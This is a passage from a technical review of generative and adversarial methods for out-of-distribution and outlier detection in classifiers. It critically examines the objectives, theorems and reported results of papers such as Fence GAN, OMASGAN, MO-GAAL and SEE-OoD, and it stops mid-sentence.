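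Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that Lee and colleagues' two-dimensional demonstration was circular. Before the generator started to learn, Lee and colleagues had trained the classifier on outliers scattered over a square around the clusters. The classifier was therefore already unsure just outside the data, and the generator only had to find regions where the classifier had seen outliers. Such outliers are not available in settings where a generator is needed.

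Vernekar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the joint objective and an untrained classifier. Even after extensive tuning, the samples lay close to the data but covered only part of the boundary, and they were too alike to improve detection much. This happens because the objective rewards each sample for being near the data and for leaving the classifier unsure, so a thousand samples crowded into one such spot can satisfy the KL term as well as a thousand spread along the boundary. The GAN terms encourage variety only to the extent that the samples match the data. Vernekar and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in higher dimensions, where there is far more boundary to cover.

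Vernekar and colleagues also dispute a more basic assumption, that a classifier trained to be unsure near the data will be unsure far from it too. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one. An input moving away from the data in a straight line eventually enters a final region that extends to infinity, where every logit changes at a constant rate. The class whose logit grows fastest ends up with a probability close to one. Vernekar and colleagues take this result from Hein and colleagues (2019).

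For example, suppose that at distance $r$ one logit is $0.3r$ and the other is $0.2r+5$. At $r=50$ both equal 15, so the classifier is unsure, as it should be on an outlier placed there. At $r=100$ the logits are 30 and 25, and the probability of the first class is 99.3%. Training on an outlier at $r=50$ therefore does not ensure that the classifier is unsure at $r=100$.

In a test with two clusters and outliers close around them, the classifier was highly confident at many points further out. Spreading the outliers over the whole test square fixed this. The first result seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' experiment on the 40-unit square, where low confidence extended beyond the outliers. The difference may be due to placement, since their outliers filled the square instead of only surrounding the clusters. For images, the argument about infinite distance does not apply directly because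 pixel values are bounded. Vernekar and colleagues think that high confidence far from the data is still likely, but they tested only low-dimensional synthetic data.

### A reject class and a different source of outliers

Vernekar and colleagues recommend adding a "reject" class for outliers instead of training the network to give them uniform probabilities. Some class must dominate far from the data. If the reject class's logit grows fastest in every outermost patch, the network rejects distant inputs with high confidence. This worked in their two-dimensional test with outliers placed only near the clusters, although they could not prove that training always produces this result.

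Lee and colleagues had found the opposite on images. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and house numbers as the training outliers, a classifier with an extra class detected none of the LSUN scenes at the 95% threshold, compared with 10.5% for the confidence loss. They attribute this to overfitting to the training outliers. Vernekar and colleagues reply that the generated outliers may not have followed the boundary well. The outliers in that comparison were real, but the objection is still partly valid because house numbers do not surround photographs of animals and vehicles. A reject class seems to need outliers on all sides of the data, which the GAN had not produced.

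In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, the same group (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) therefore built another generator, a conditional variational autoencoder. This network compresses an image of a given class into a few latent numbers, from which a decoder rebuilds the image. The group assumes that real images lie near a thin curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all pixel arrays, and that the decoder traces this surface as the latent numbers vary. The manifold has two kinds of edge, and the group generates outliers for both.

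Some outliers leave the surface. The derivatives of the decoder show which directions run along it at a given image, and any direction at right angles to all of these leads off it. The method picks a random unit vector $v$ of this kind and adds it to a training image $x$:

$$\tilde{x}=x+t\,v,\qquad t\text{ drawn uniformly from }[0.1,\,1].$$

Every training image can be a starting point, so the outliers are spread across the whole dataset and cannot collapse to one place. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels and the autoencoder uses 8 latent numbers, which leaves 776 independent directions off the surface. Covering them all would take a lot of computation, but in practice a few outliers per image were enough to enclose the data.

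Other outliers stay on the surface but lie at the edge of a class. For each class, the method fits a Gaussian to the latent vectors, finds the ellipsoid that contains 95% of the training data, and decodes points from the ellipsoid's boundary. These outliers may overlap with the training data, since 5% of it lies farther out.

The table compares the FPR95 (lower is better) of a plain softmax classifier, Lee and colleagues' method, and the new generator with a reject class. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

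| ID data | OOD data | Plain softmax | Lee and colleagues | Autoencoder outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | handwritten letters | 28.0 | 31.0 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | handwritten digits | 84.5 | 87.4 | 4.1 |
| five Fashion-MNIST classes | the other five | 73.5 | 55.8 | 19.7 |
| digits 0–4 | digits 5–9 | 18.2 | 21.9 | 23.0 |

The autoencoder's outliers worked far better in the first three tests, but in the last they worked slightly worse than using no outliers. Lee and colleagues' method improved on the plain classifier in only one of the four tests. The gap might be smaller elsewhere, because Vernekar and colleagues ran Lee and colleagues' method themselves and the test images were simple and greyscale. They left colour photographs, such as those in CIFAR-10, for future work.

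### Holding samples at a chosen score

A different way to keep samples at the boundary is to change what the generator wants from the discriminator. In Ngo, Winarto and colleagues (2019), in *Fence GAN*, the generator aims for a fixed score $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 instead of the highest possible one, on the theory that inputs inside the data score higher, inputs far outside score lower, and those at the edge score about $\alpha$. The generator minimises

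$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\big|\alpha-D(G(z_i))\big|\;+\;\eta\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|G(z_i)-\mu\|\right)^{-1},$$

where $N$ is the number of samples in the batch, $\mu$ is their average and $\eta$ is a weight.

The first part is the encirclement loss. With $\alpha=0.5$, samples that score 0.9 and 0.1 both have a loss of $\log 0.4\approx-0.92$, and one that scores 0.51 has a loss of −4.61. Because of the logarithm, the loss goes to minus infinity as a sample's score approaches $\alpha$, so a single sample that scores exactly $\alpha$ can outweigh all the others. The second part, the dispersion loss, falls as the samples move away from their common centre. It is meant to prevent the partial coverage that Vernekar and colleagues observed, because the encirclement loss is just as low when all samples sit at one point of the boundary.

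Ngo and colleagues also give generated samples a weight $\gamma$ of at most 1 in the discriminator's loss. As these samples get closer to the data, accepting the data conflicts more with rejecting the samples, and a low $\gamma$ gives priority to accepting the data.

Whether all this puts samples outside the data is doubtful in theory. With the weight $\gamma$, the ideal discriminator is $D=p_{\text{in}}/(p_{\text{in}}+\gamma p_G)$, so a sample scores exactly $\alpha$ where

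$$p_G(x)=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha\gamma}\,p_{\text{in}}(x).$$

For CIFAR-10, Ngo and colleagues used $\alpha=\gamma=0.5$, which gives $p_G=2p_{\text{in}}$. A generator can meet this target exactly by copying any half of the ID data at twice the density. For handwritten digits they set both values to 0.1, which raises the factor to 90, so the generator can copy just one ninetieth of the data. The dispersion loss would favour a portion far from the centre, so the output would be closer to a set of unusual ID images than to a boundary outside the ID data.

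The results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this worry. With ships as the anomaly and the other nine classes as normal data, the generated images looked fairly realistic, and their scores spread over the whole range instead of settling at 0.5. The discriminator gave airplanes, which were normal, an average score of 0.505, slightly below the 0.521 it gave ships. AUROC was at least 60% for all ten choices of anomalous class, and the method beat its rivals on nine. This was progress on a hard test in 2019 (the rival GANomaly barely exceeded 50% when birds were the anomaly), but the method is not a reliable detector.

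On KDD99, a table of network connections, Fence GAN had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.95. The best version of an earlier GAN method had 0.94, a difference smaller than the reported variation between runs. On two-dimensional data, good settings produced a tight ring of samples around the data, while poor ones produced a single clump, a loose ring or samples mixed in with the data. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2020), a review of the field, warns that unstable GAN training can make the quality of the samples, and therefore of the detector, vary.

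### Measuring the distance directly

*OMASGAN* (2021) replaces the indirect pull of a discriminator with an explicit distance. It first trains a classic generator $G$ to imitate the data and then freezes it. A further generator $B$ learns to produce boundary samples by minimising

$$-m(B,G)+\mu\,d(B,G)+\nu\,s(B),$$

where $\mu$ and $\nu$ are weights. The first term rewards a large divergence $m$ between the samples of $B$ and those of $G$, which drives $B$ off the data. The second penalises the distance from each boundary sample to the nearest sample from $G$. Once the two distributions no longer overlap, a bounded divergence such as Jensen-Shannon has nothing more to gain, but the distance keeps pulling the samples closer. Lee and colleagues' objective has no such term.

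The scattering term $s$ compares pairs of noise vectors with the samples that $B$ makes from them:

$$s=\text{average of }\frac{\|z_i-z_j\|}{\|B(z_i)-B(z_j)\|}.$$

If two noise vectors lie 1 unit apart and their samples 0.01 apart, the pair contributes 100 to the penalty. The penalty is therefore large for a generator that maps all its noise to one spot. This directly discourages mode collapse, whereas Fence GAN only requires samples to be far from their centre, which two distant clumps can satisfy.

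Finally, the method trains a new generator to match the data while avoiding the boundary samples, and a new discriminator to separate the boundary samples from real and generated normal samples. The final score combines this discriminator's output with a measure of how far the input lies from the new generator's distribution.

*OMASGAN* proves that a best set of weights for $B$ exists, using the fact that a continuous function on a closed, bounded set has a minimum. It does not prove that the samples from $B$ cover the boundary evenly. The boundary is also $G$'s, not the data's, so if $G$ has missed one kind of normal input, nothing in the objective stops $B$ from placing its outliers there.

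The paper claims that, with one class held out at a time, average AUROC rises over earlier models by at least 0.24 on handwritten digits and 0.07 on CIFAR-10. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the best earlier model averaged at most 0.76 on digits. Fence GAN's weak result on CIFAR-10 shows that this kind of test is hard for GAN methods, but a score this low on digits also suggests that the earlier models were not strong.

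### One generator or several

Another response to poor coverage is to train several generators, each on its own part of the data. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) took this approach in *Generative Adversarial Active Learning for Unsupervised Outlier Detection* after a single generator failed. Their task differs slightly from OOD detection because the detector learns from unlabelled tables of numbers that already contain a few outliers.

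SO-GAAL, the single-generator version, is a classic GAN whose discriminator serves as the detector. Early in training, the generated points are scattered over the whole space, and they move towards the data as the generator learns. Partway through this move, they make good outliers. In a small example, the detector separated all true outliers from normal points during the first 100 iterations and learned a good boundary over the next 100, but its accuracy collapsed near equilibrium.

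The formula for the ideal discriminator explains the collapse. By then the generator has moved into one part of the data and covers it densely. At a normal point there, the data density might be 0.4 and the generator's 1.2, so $D=0.4/1.6=0.25$. At a true outlier elsewhere, the densities might be 0.01 and 0.002, so $D=0.83$. The detector therefore scores the outlier as more normal than the normal point. Stopping earlier would avoid this, but the training losses do not show when to stop. Kong and Ramanan had the same difficulty with image features.

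MO-GAAL uses $k$ generators, ten in the main experiments. At every iteration it sorts the data by the discriminator's score and divides them into $k$ equal groups. Each generator $G_i$ then gets a target $T_i$, the lowest score in its group, and minimises

$$-\big[T_i\log D(G_i(z))+(1-T_i)\log(1-D(G_i(z)))\big],$$

averaged over its samples. This loss is smallest when $D(G_i(z))=T_i$. If one group's scores run from 0.6 to 0.7, its generator aims for 0.6. The idea resembles Fence GAN's target $\alpha$, but with ten levels that move as training proceeds. The grouping assumes that points with similar scores lie close together, which need not be true, since two separate clusters can easily have the same score. To keep the combined samples from matching the data exactly, the method produces more of them around the less concentrated groups.

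On WDBC, a table of 357 benign breast tumours and 10 malignant ones, SO-GAAL had an AUROC of 0.033, so it almost always scored benign tumours as more anomalous than malignant ones. MO-GAAL reached 0.964. Using uniformly random points instead of a trained generator gave 0.947.

Across the 14 datasets that Liu, Li and colleagues report, the average AUROC was 0.70 for uniform random outliers, 0.71 for SO-GAAL and 0.85 for MO-GAAL. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from using ten generators instead of one. But a simple detector that generates no outliers, and scores each point by the distance to its nearest neighbours, averaged 0.84. Liu, Li and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between it and MO-GAAL, though they note that they used the best neighbourhood size for the simple detector on each dataset, which a user without labels could not do.

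A more recent successor goes back to one generator and multiplies the detectors instead. Cribeiro-Ramallo, Arzamasov and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Subspace Adversarial Active Learning for Outlier Detection in Multiple Views*, give each detector $D_i$ a different subset of the table's columns, because some outliers are visible only in a few columns and disappear among irrelevant ones in the full table. The objective adds up one classic game per subset,

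$$\min_G\max_{D_1,\dots,D_k}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}V(G,D_i),$$

and the final score is the average of the detectors' outputs. After the game settles, the method freezes the generator and trains the detectors further. Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues report better results than popular rivals on 22 benchmark datasets.

Their theorem is harder to accept. It states that every detector outputs one half at the solution of the game, and that training the detectors further against the frozen generator turns each output into the density of the normal data. But if the frozen generator matches the data, one half remains the best possible output however long the detectors train. The detectors can get a useful signal only where the generator fails to match the data, and nothing in this objective pushes those mismatches towards the boundary.

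## What changes when a few real outliers guide the generator?

A generator that learns only from ID data has no information about the outliers a detector will meet, but developers often have a few examples. A factory that sorts defects by type may have a few pictures of defects that fit none of its classes. In *SEE-OoD*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2023) add such examples to the adversarial training of the generator and classifier. They argue that a detector trained on a few real outliers overfits to them, while outliers generated from ID data alone can miss the ones that matter. Their generator is meant to use what the classifier learns from the real outliers to explore beyond them.

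### The Wasserstein score

The method uses the score from *WOOD* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2021). The score is the Wasserstein distance from the classifier's output $p$, a distribution over the $K$ classes, to the nearest fully confident output, which puts all the probability on one class. This distance is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability, where a matrix $M$ gives the cost $M_{jk}$ of moving one unit from class $j$ to class $k$.

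To reach full confidence in class $k$, every $p_j$ has to move to $k$. There is only one way to do this, and it costs $\sum_j p_jM_{jk}$. If every move between different classes costs 1 and staying put costs nothing, the sum is $1-p_k$. The nearest confident output is the one for the most probable class, so the score is

$$S(x)=\min_k\,(1-p_k)=1-\max_k p_k.$$

A higher score means an input is more outlying. With ten classes, an output of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others scores 0.09, and a uniform output scores the maximum, 0.9. With equal costs, the score ranks inputs in exactly the reverse order of Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier detectors for relying on the largest softmax probability, but this version of their score relies on it too.

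Unequal costs would change the scores substantially. Song and colleagues give the example of road signs, where a crosswalk sign is closer to a stop sign than to a highway sign. If moving probability between crosswalk and stop signs costs only 0.2, an output split evenly between them scores 0.1 instead of 0.5. But they use equal costs in all their experiments.

The score also shares a weakness with the baseline. A blurred digit that could be a 3 or a 5 may get a probability of 0.5 for each, and so score 0.5, even though it is normal data. *Position*, a critique of detectors built on classifiers, argues that such scores confuse uncertainty with being OOD, and that outlier exposure does not fix this.

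WOOD has no generator. It minimises the classification loss minus $\beta$ times the average score of real outliers, with $\beta=0.1$ chosen by grid search. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Wang and colleagues report that WOOD accepted 0.05% of house-number images at the 95% threshold, while ODIN, an earlier method that adjusts the inputs and outputs of a trained classifier, accepted 15.9%. The comparison favours WOOD because its training outliers seem to have come from the same dataset as the test outliers.

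A drawback of WOOD's outlier loss is that the classifier learns slowly from the outliers it gets most badly wrong. The loss's slope with respect to the top class's logit is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the top probability. At $p=0.99$ the slope is about 0.01, compared with 0.89 for the uniform-probability loss with ten classes.

### The objective and its updates

Song and colleagues add a generator to WOOD. Their discriminator $D$ is the classifier itself, so it outputs $K$ class probabilities instead of a single number, and it serves as the detector after training. The objective is

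$$\min_D\max_G\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[-\log D_y(x)]-\beta_{\text{OoD}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}[S(x)]+\beta_z\,\mathbb{E}_z[S(G(z))],$$

where $D_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct class $y$. The first term trains the classifier on ID data. The second rewards it for being unsure about real outliers. The third depends on both players: the generator tries to raise the score of its samples, and the discriminator tries to lower it.

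Training alternates between two updates:

1. The discriminator takes a gradient step downwards on all three terms, using a batch of ID data, a batch of real outliers and a batch of generated samples.
2. The generator takes a step upwards on the third term, using new samples.

For the image experiments, Song and colleagues set the weights on the two outlier terms, $\beta_{\text{OoD}}$ and $\beta_z$, to 0.1 and 0.001. If the classifier gives an ID image 0.9 for its correct class, a real outlier scores 0.5 and a generated sample scores 0.8, the three terms are 0.105, −0.05 and 0.0008. Generated samples therefore contribute very little to the discriminator's loss. The small $\beta_z$ hardly slows the generator, because its optimiser, Adam, rescales the gradients.

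### How the game differs from a classic GAN

The last two terms of Song and colleagues' objective have the same structure as the classic GAN objective, but with real outliers in place of the real data. A generator that learned to copy these outliers could still produce useful samples for training a detector, unlike one that learned to copy in-distribution data.

The generator does not have to copy the real outliers, though. Its reward depends only on the score, and any input that leaves the classifier completely unsure gets the maximum, which is 0.875 with eight classes. A patch of static that reaches this maximum earns the same reward as a perfect image of an outlier. Song and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage because it lets the generator explore beyond the outliers it was given.

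This freedom has drawbacks. Unlike Lee and colleagues' objective, which pulls samples towards the ID data, this one has no term that keeps them close. It also has no term for variety, so nothing in it discourages mode collapse.

### Does the discriminator learn to reject the generated samples?

Exploration helps only if the discriminator learns that the regions the generator explores are OOD. The objective printed by Song and colleagues has the opposite effect, although they write that the discriminator gives high scores to more and more of these regions. The third term has a plus sign and the discriminator minimises it, so each discriminator step lowers the score of generated samples. For example, if a sample's most likely class has a probability of 0.3, its score is 0.7. The step raises the 0.3, making the classifier more confident that the sample belongs to a known class.

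The step-by-step algorithm has the same sign, so this is not a slip in one formula. But an appendix to the paper rewrites the third term as $\beta_z$ times the largest entry of the vector $1-D(x)$, which is $1-\min_k D_k(x)$, and presents this as the same objective. Leaving out the weight, both expressions equal 0.9 for a uniform output over ten classes, but for the confident output above, the original is 0.09 and the rewritten one is 0.99. Minimising the rewritten version would instead make the classifier less sure about generated samples, as the paper's prose describes.

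The sign determines whether the generator and discriminator compete or cooperate. With the printed sign, the score stays high near real outliers, while the discriminator lowers it wherever else the generator produces samples. The rejected region would then probably stay close to the known outliers, which is the overfitting that the method is supposed to prevent. With the opposite sign, both networks are trained to raise the scores of generated samples, much as Lee and colleagues' generator and classifier work together. Song and colleagues' optimality theorem gives generated samples the maximum score, but this does not settle which version they ran.

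They also tried the method on two-dimensional data with three clusters of ID points and only two training outliers. With a small $\beta_z$ and two discriminator updates per generator update, the rejected region stayed around the real outliers but was larger than WOOD's. With $\beta_z$ at 100 and three generator updates per discriminator update, the generated points ended up far from the real outliers, and the rejected region was again larger than WOOD's. This is hard to explain with the printed sign, since such a large weight should make the classifier confident about generated points. The simulation shows no gain in detection because WOOD also detected every test outlier.

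The code for SEE-OoD would show which sign the experiments used, but it does not seem to be public, although Wang and colleagues released theirs for WOOD. The reported results fit the paper's prose better than its printed algorithm, so the experiments may have used the opposite sign from the one printed, but this is a guess.

### Results with balanced and one-class outliers

Song and colleagues ran most of their tests within a single dataset by training the classifier on some classes and treating the others as OOD. This is harder than telling two datasets apart. On Fashion-MNIST, the OOD classes were bags and ankle boots, and the eight ID classes included sneakers and sandals. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the OOD classes were the digits 8 and 9.

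In the balanced regime, the detector trained on equal numbers of outliers from both OOD classes. In the one-class regime, it trained on only bags or only 8s, but the test still included both classes. The number of training outliers per class rose in steps from 4 to 4,096. Song and colleagues repeated each SEE-OoD and WOOD experiment three times and averaged the results.

The table shows the percentage of OOD images detected at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. "Energy" is a classifier fine-tuned with the energy margin loss on the same real outliers.

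| Test | Method | 4 per class | 8 | 16 | 64 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, balanced | SEE-OoD | 79.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | WOOD | 72.3 | 78.3 | 88.5 | 95.9 | 99.5 |
| | Energy | 75.3 | 84.8 | 91.0 | 95.6 | 98.6 |
| SVHN, balanced | SEE-OoD | 59.0 | 95.5 | 98.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| | WOOD | 59.9 | 69.2 | 73.0 | 86.7 | 98.1 |
| | Energy | 81.5 | 81.9 | 86.1 | 91.2 | 97.6 |
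| Fashion-MNIST, bags only | SEE-OoD | 48.3 | 71.3 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| | WOOD | 50.1 | 52.1 | 56.6 | 65.9 | 66.2 |
| | Energy | 69.4 | 70.1 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| SVHN, 8s only | SEE-OoD | 46.4 | 42.7 | 84.6 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| | WOOD | 52.0 | 57.1 | 64.1 | 75.8 | 88.1 |
| | Energy | 75.8 | 79.8 | 81.6 | 88.1 | 91.2 |

With eight outliers from each of two Fashion-MNIST classes, SEE-OoD detected 99.85% of outliers, which Song and colleagues call perfect separation. The other two methods did not reach that rate even with 4,096 outliers per class.

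The one-class tests are a better measure of exploration, because the training outliers contain no examples of the second class. In the bags-only test, half of the test outliers are ankle boots, so a detector that caught every bag and no boots would score 50%. SEE-OoD scored 98.8% with 64 training outliers, which means it caught at least 97% of the boots. In the corresponding test on SVHN, SEE-OoD was close to perfect with 64 or more training outliers, while Song and colleagues describe WOOD and the energy method as levelling off at about 85% and 91%.

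With very few outliers, however, SEE-OoD often did worse than the energy method. It did worse in three of the four tests with four outliers per class, and it trailed by 37 points on SVHN with eight images of the digit 8. It could even do worse than a method that used no outliers. On SVHN, an ordinary classifier with the energy score detected 72.7% of the OOD digits, compared with 59.0% for SEE-OoD trained on four examples of each. These figures contradict Song and colleagues' claim that the method is guaranteed to improve detection whatever equilibrium it reaches.

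In the same experiments, Lee and colleagues' GAN, which trains without real outliers, detected 41.8% of the OOD images on Fashion-MNIST and 34.4% on SVHN, both well below the ordinary classifier with the energy score. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Song and colleagues could not get the GAN to converge with their DenseNet classifier.

Tests in which the outliers came from a different dataset than the ID data left little room for improvement. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and four SVHN training images per digit as outliers, SEE-OoD detected 99.1% of the SVHN test images, the energy method 98.7% and WOOD 95.8%.

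### How much the results support exploration

The balanced tests measure how well a detector learns from a few labelled examples of the same classes it will face. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar text, notes that such representative examples are hard to find in practice. Even in the one-class tests, the seen and unseen outliers come from the same dataset and are the same kind of image. Training on outliers from one dataset and testing on those from another would be a better test of exploration, but Song and colleagues did not do this. Their images are also small, between 28 and 32 pixels wide, and mostly show digits or clothing.

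In one of the best results, SEE-OoD had 512 training images of the digit 8 and detected all 3,255 of SVHN's test outliers in each of three runs, even at a stricter threshold that accepted 99% of ID images. About half of those outliers were 9s, which it had never seen. At the same threshold, WOOD detected 95.6% after training on 4,096 examples of each digit. SEE-OoD's perfect score is surprising for photographs of unseen digits. It could mean that exploration works very well, but it could also come from an error in the evaluation. An independent replication would help determine which, but none seems to have appeared.

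The comparison with WOOD also does not isolate the generator's effect. WOOD trained for 100 epochs with the settings from its original paper, while SEE-OoD trained for 16, with different batch sizes and with learning rates that varied between datasets. Setting $\beta_z$ to zero and changing nothing else would show how much the generated samples contribute, but Song and colleagues do not report this test.

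The method comes with a statistical guarantee that the loss measured on the training samples is close to the true loss. The guarantee requires the number of samples from each source, including the real outliers, to grow in proportion to the number of weights in the discriminator. Modern networks have far more weights than there are real outliers available in this setting, so the guarantee does not cover the case the method was designed for.

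The method is also hard to tune. Song and colleagues acknowledge that on real data it is difficult to control the balance between the two networks through the settings, and that the right choice often depends on the dataset. There were too many combinations to search, so they chose settings based on intuitions from the two-dimensional simulation. Some results were also unstable. With eight bags as training outliers, the three runs averaged 71.3% but differed from that figure by a mean of 7.7 points, so a developer with that few examples could get a much better or worse detector by chance.

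## Does it matter whether the detector or the adversary moves first?

Song and colleagues put the discriminator on the outside of their objective and the generator on the inside, while a classic GAN has them the other way round. This arrangement sets the order of play. The outer player commits to a strategy first, and the inner player sees it and chooses the best reply. Yin and colleagues compare the two orders, using the classic GAN's payoff for both:

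$$U(D,p_T)=\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{in}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{p_T}[\log(1-D(x))].$$

Here $p_T$ is the distribution of the adversary's outliers. The adversary moves existing outliers through the input space to minimize $U$, without using a generator network, while the detector tries to maximize it. In the minimax game, $\min_{p_T}\max_D U$, the adversary commits first, as in a classic GAN. In the maximin game, $\max_D\min_{p_T}U$, the detector commits first, and the adversary then places its outliers where they lower $U$ the most for that detector.

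Going second is never a disadvantage, so the minimax value (adversary first) is always at least as high as the maximin value (detector first). Suppose each player picks A or B, and the detector scores a point if the two choices match. If the adversary commits first, the detector copies its choice and scores 1. If the detector commits first, the adversary picks the other letter and the detector scores 0. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the minimax and maximin values are equal if the payoff is convex in the minimising player's strategy and concave in the maximising player's. $U$ meets both conditions when $D$ can be any function, because $U$ is linear in $p_T$ and both logarithms are concave in $D$. The order of play therefore doesn't affect the value, but it can still affect which strategies are optimal.

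### The optimum when the detector commits first

Suppose the adversary can put its outliers anywhere. Take any detector $D$ and let $\alpha$ be its highest output. Since $\log(1-D)$ is lowest where $D$ is highest, the adversary's best reply is to put every outlier where $D=\alpha$, which makes the second term of $U$ equal to $\log(1-\alpha)$. The first term is at most $\log\alpha$, because no input scores above $\alpha$. Together these give

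$$\min_{p_T}U(D,p_T)\;\le\;\log\alpha+\log(1-\alpha).$$

The derivative of the right-hand side is $1/\alpha-1/(1-\alpha)$, which is zero at $\alpha=1/2$. The bound there is $-\log 4\approx-1.39$, compared with −2.41 at $\alpha=0.9$ and −1.56 at $\alpha=0.3$. A detector reaches −1.39 only if it outputs one half on the ID data and at most one half everywhere else. The adversary's outliers can then lie anywhere that $D=1/2$.

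To see why the detector must not exceed this ceiling, suppose it outputs 0.5 on the ID data but 0.6 on pictures of apples. The adversary would make every outlier a picture of an apple, and the payoff would fall to $\log 0.5+\log 0.4=-1.61$.

The classic game also has the value $-\log 4$, so the two orders differ only in what they leave undetermined:

| | Adversary commits first (minimax) | Detector commits first (maximin) |
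|---|---|---|
| Value | $-\log 4$ | $-\log 4$ |
| Adversary's distribution | exactly $p_{\text{in}}$ | any distribution on inputs where $D=1/2$ |
| Detector on ID data | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Detector elsewhere | anything | at most 1/2 |

Moving first is harder for the detector because it has to detect outliers anywhere in the input space, whereas a detector that moves second only has to detect the ones the adversary has already generated.

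When the detector moves first, the adversary is the player with more than one best move. Suppose 80% of the ID data are of kind A and 20% are of kind B, and the detector $D$ outputs 0.5 on both. The adversary can then make all its outliers A and still hold the payoff at −1.39. If it had to choose those outliers first, the detector could reply with 0.44 on A and 1 on B, which would raise the payoff to −1.24. Yin and colleagues conclude that the minimax game, where the adversary moves first, suits generating new samples, and the maximin game, where the detector moves first, suits detection.

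### The constant detector

A detector that outputs one half for every input also satisfies the maximin condition, even though it cannot tell ID from OOD data. The objective gives it the same value as a detector that separates the two perfectly, so an optimal detector is not necessarily useful.

This happens because the adversary can copy the ID data. Lowering $D$ on apples from 0.5 to 0.1 doesn't help the detector, since the adversary can put its outliers on the ID data, where $D$ is still 0.5. The detector's payoff falls if it scores any OOD input above the ID data, but doesn't rise if it scores OOD inputs below it.

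Yin and colleagues base their case for OOD detection on a claim in their discussion that the ideal $D$ is strictly below one half outside the data, but they prove only that it is at most one half. They concede that the theoretically optimal solution "seems not very interesting" and rely on the training algorithm to find a better one.

### How training selects a useful detector

The algorithm needs a set of starting outliers, whose distribution we can call $p_0$. It repeats three steps:

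1. Draw a batch of ID data and a batch of starting outliers from $p_0$.
2. Move each outlier uphill on $D$ by taking $K$ steps of a fixed length $\gamma$ in the direction of the gradient:

$$x\leftarrow x+\gamma\,\frac{\nabla D(x)}{\|\nabla D(x)\|}.$$

3. Change the detector's weights by one gradient step that raises $D$ on the ID data and lowers it on the moved outliers.

(The printed algorithm has the outliers minimise $D$ in the second step, but the explanation around it makes clear that this is a slip.)

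The order of play here is a matter of how far each player is optimized before the other is updated. The outliers complete their full ascent against a fixed detector, and then the detector takes a single step. In their simulation of the minimax game, Yin and colleagues instead trained the detector to convergence, then moved the outliers a single step from their previous positions.

A network with random weights has many false peaks, which are places away from the data where $D$ is higher than at all nearby inputs. Suppose inputs lie on a line from 0 to 10, with the ID data at 8, a false peak at 2 and a valley at 5. Outliers that start between 0 and 5 climb to 2, and the next update lowers $D$ there. After enough rounds, the false peak is gone and $D$ rises toward 8 from everywhere on the line. But if all the outliers start between 6 and 7, they climb to the data at 8, and the peak at 2 remains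 because no outlier reaches it.

Yin and colleagues saw both outcomes in two-dimensional experiments. When the starting outliers filled only the bottom-left corner of a square, the trained detector had outputs above one half in places with no data. When the starting outliers covered the square evenly, the detector's final outputs were highest on the data in every trial, with no false peaks.

A constant detector does not stay constant under this procedure. Its gradient is zero, so the outliers stay at their starting points, and the next update lowers $D$ there while raising it on the data. The useful solution therefore comes from the spread of the starting outliers, which does not appear in the maximin objective. The detector found in the simulation was still nearly constant, with outputs between about 0.499 and 0.500 over the whole square. Such a small gap is enough in principle, because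 AUROC depends only on the ranking.

### Does the algorithm always converge?

Yin and colleagues claim that if $D$ has enough capacity and $p_0$ has non-zero density everywhere outside the support of the ID data, training should end, from any initial weights, with $D$ at its maximum of one half on the data and no local maxima elsewhere. They reason that every false peak is surrounded by a basin from which climbing leads to the peak, and that enough starting outliers eventually fall into the basin to flatten it. New peaks may appear during training, but because the integral of $D$ outside the data is finite, they argue that it cannot decrease infinitely many times and that the peaks must run out.

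This last step does not follow, because a finite quantity can fall infinitely often if the drops keep shrinking. For example, drops of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on add up to only 0.2.

The integral could also go up. When training raises $D$ on a photograph of a cat, it normally raises $D$ on similar photographs too. The argument avoids this by assuming that training on ID data has no effect on $D$ anywhere else, which is unrealistic for a network whose weights affect its output on every input. The argument deals only with isolated peaks, so it does not cover the constant detector, which is flat everywhere. It also does not explain why $D$ should settle at exactly one half on the data.

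The condition on $p_0$ is easy to meet in theory, since uniform noise has non-zero density everywhere, but it helps little in practice when the space has thousands of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. Suppose the basin of a false peak is a box that spans 99% of each number's range. A uniformly random image would land in this basin with probability $0.99^{3072}$, or about 4 in 100 trillion, so training would almost certainly end before any starting outlier landed there.

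The steps also have to be short. With steps of length 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the detector became worse at telling the moved outliers from the data as $K$ rose, as the theory predicts. With steps of length 0.6, it soon separated the two perfectly but stopped recognising outliers that had not moved. The long steps probably produced noisy images that were easy to spot.

A later version of the work, *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and Rohde, 2022), keeps the theorem about the optimum but drops the convergence claim. Instead, it explains informally how training removes false peaks and supports this explanation with two-dimensional simulations.

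### An adversary with limited reach

The maximin optimum changes if the adversary can move outliers only within some region $S$ of the input space. Let $m$ be the share of the ID data that lies in $S$. The detector can safely output 1 on the other ID data, since no outlier can get there. If its highest output within $S$ is $\alpha$, the payoff is at most

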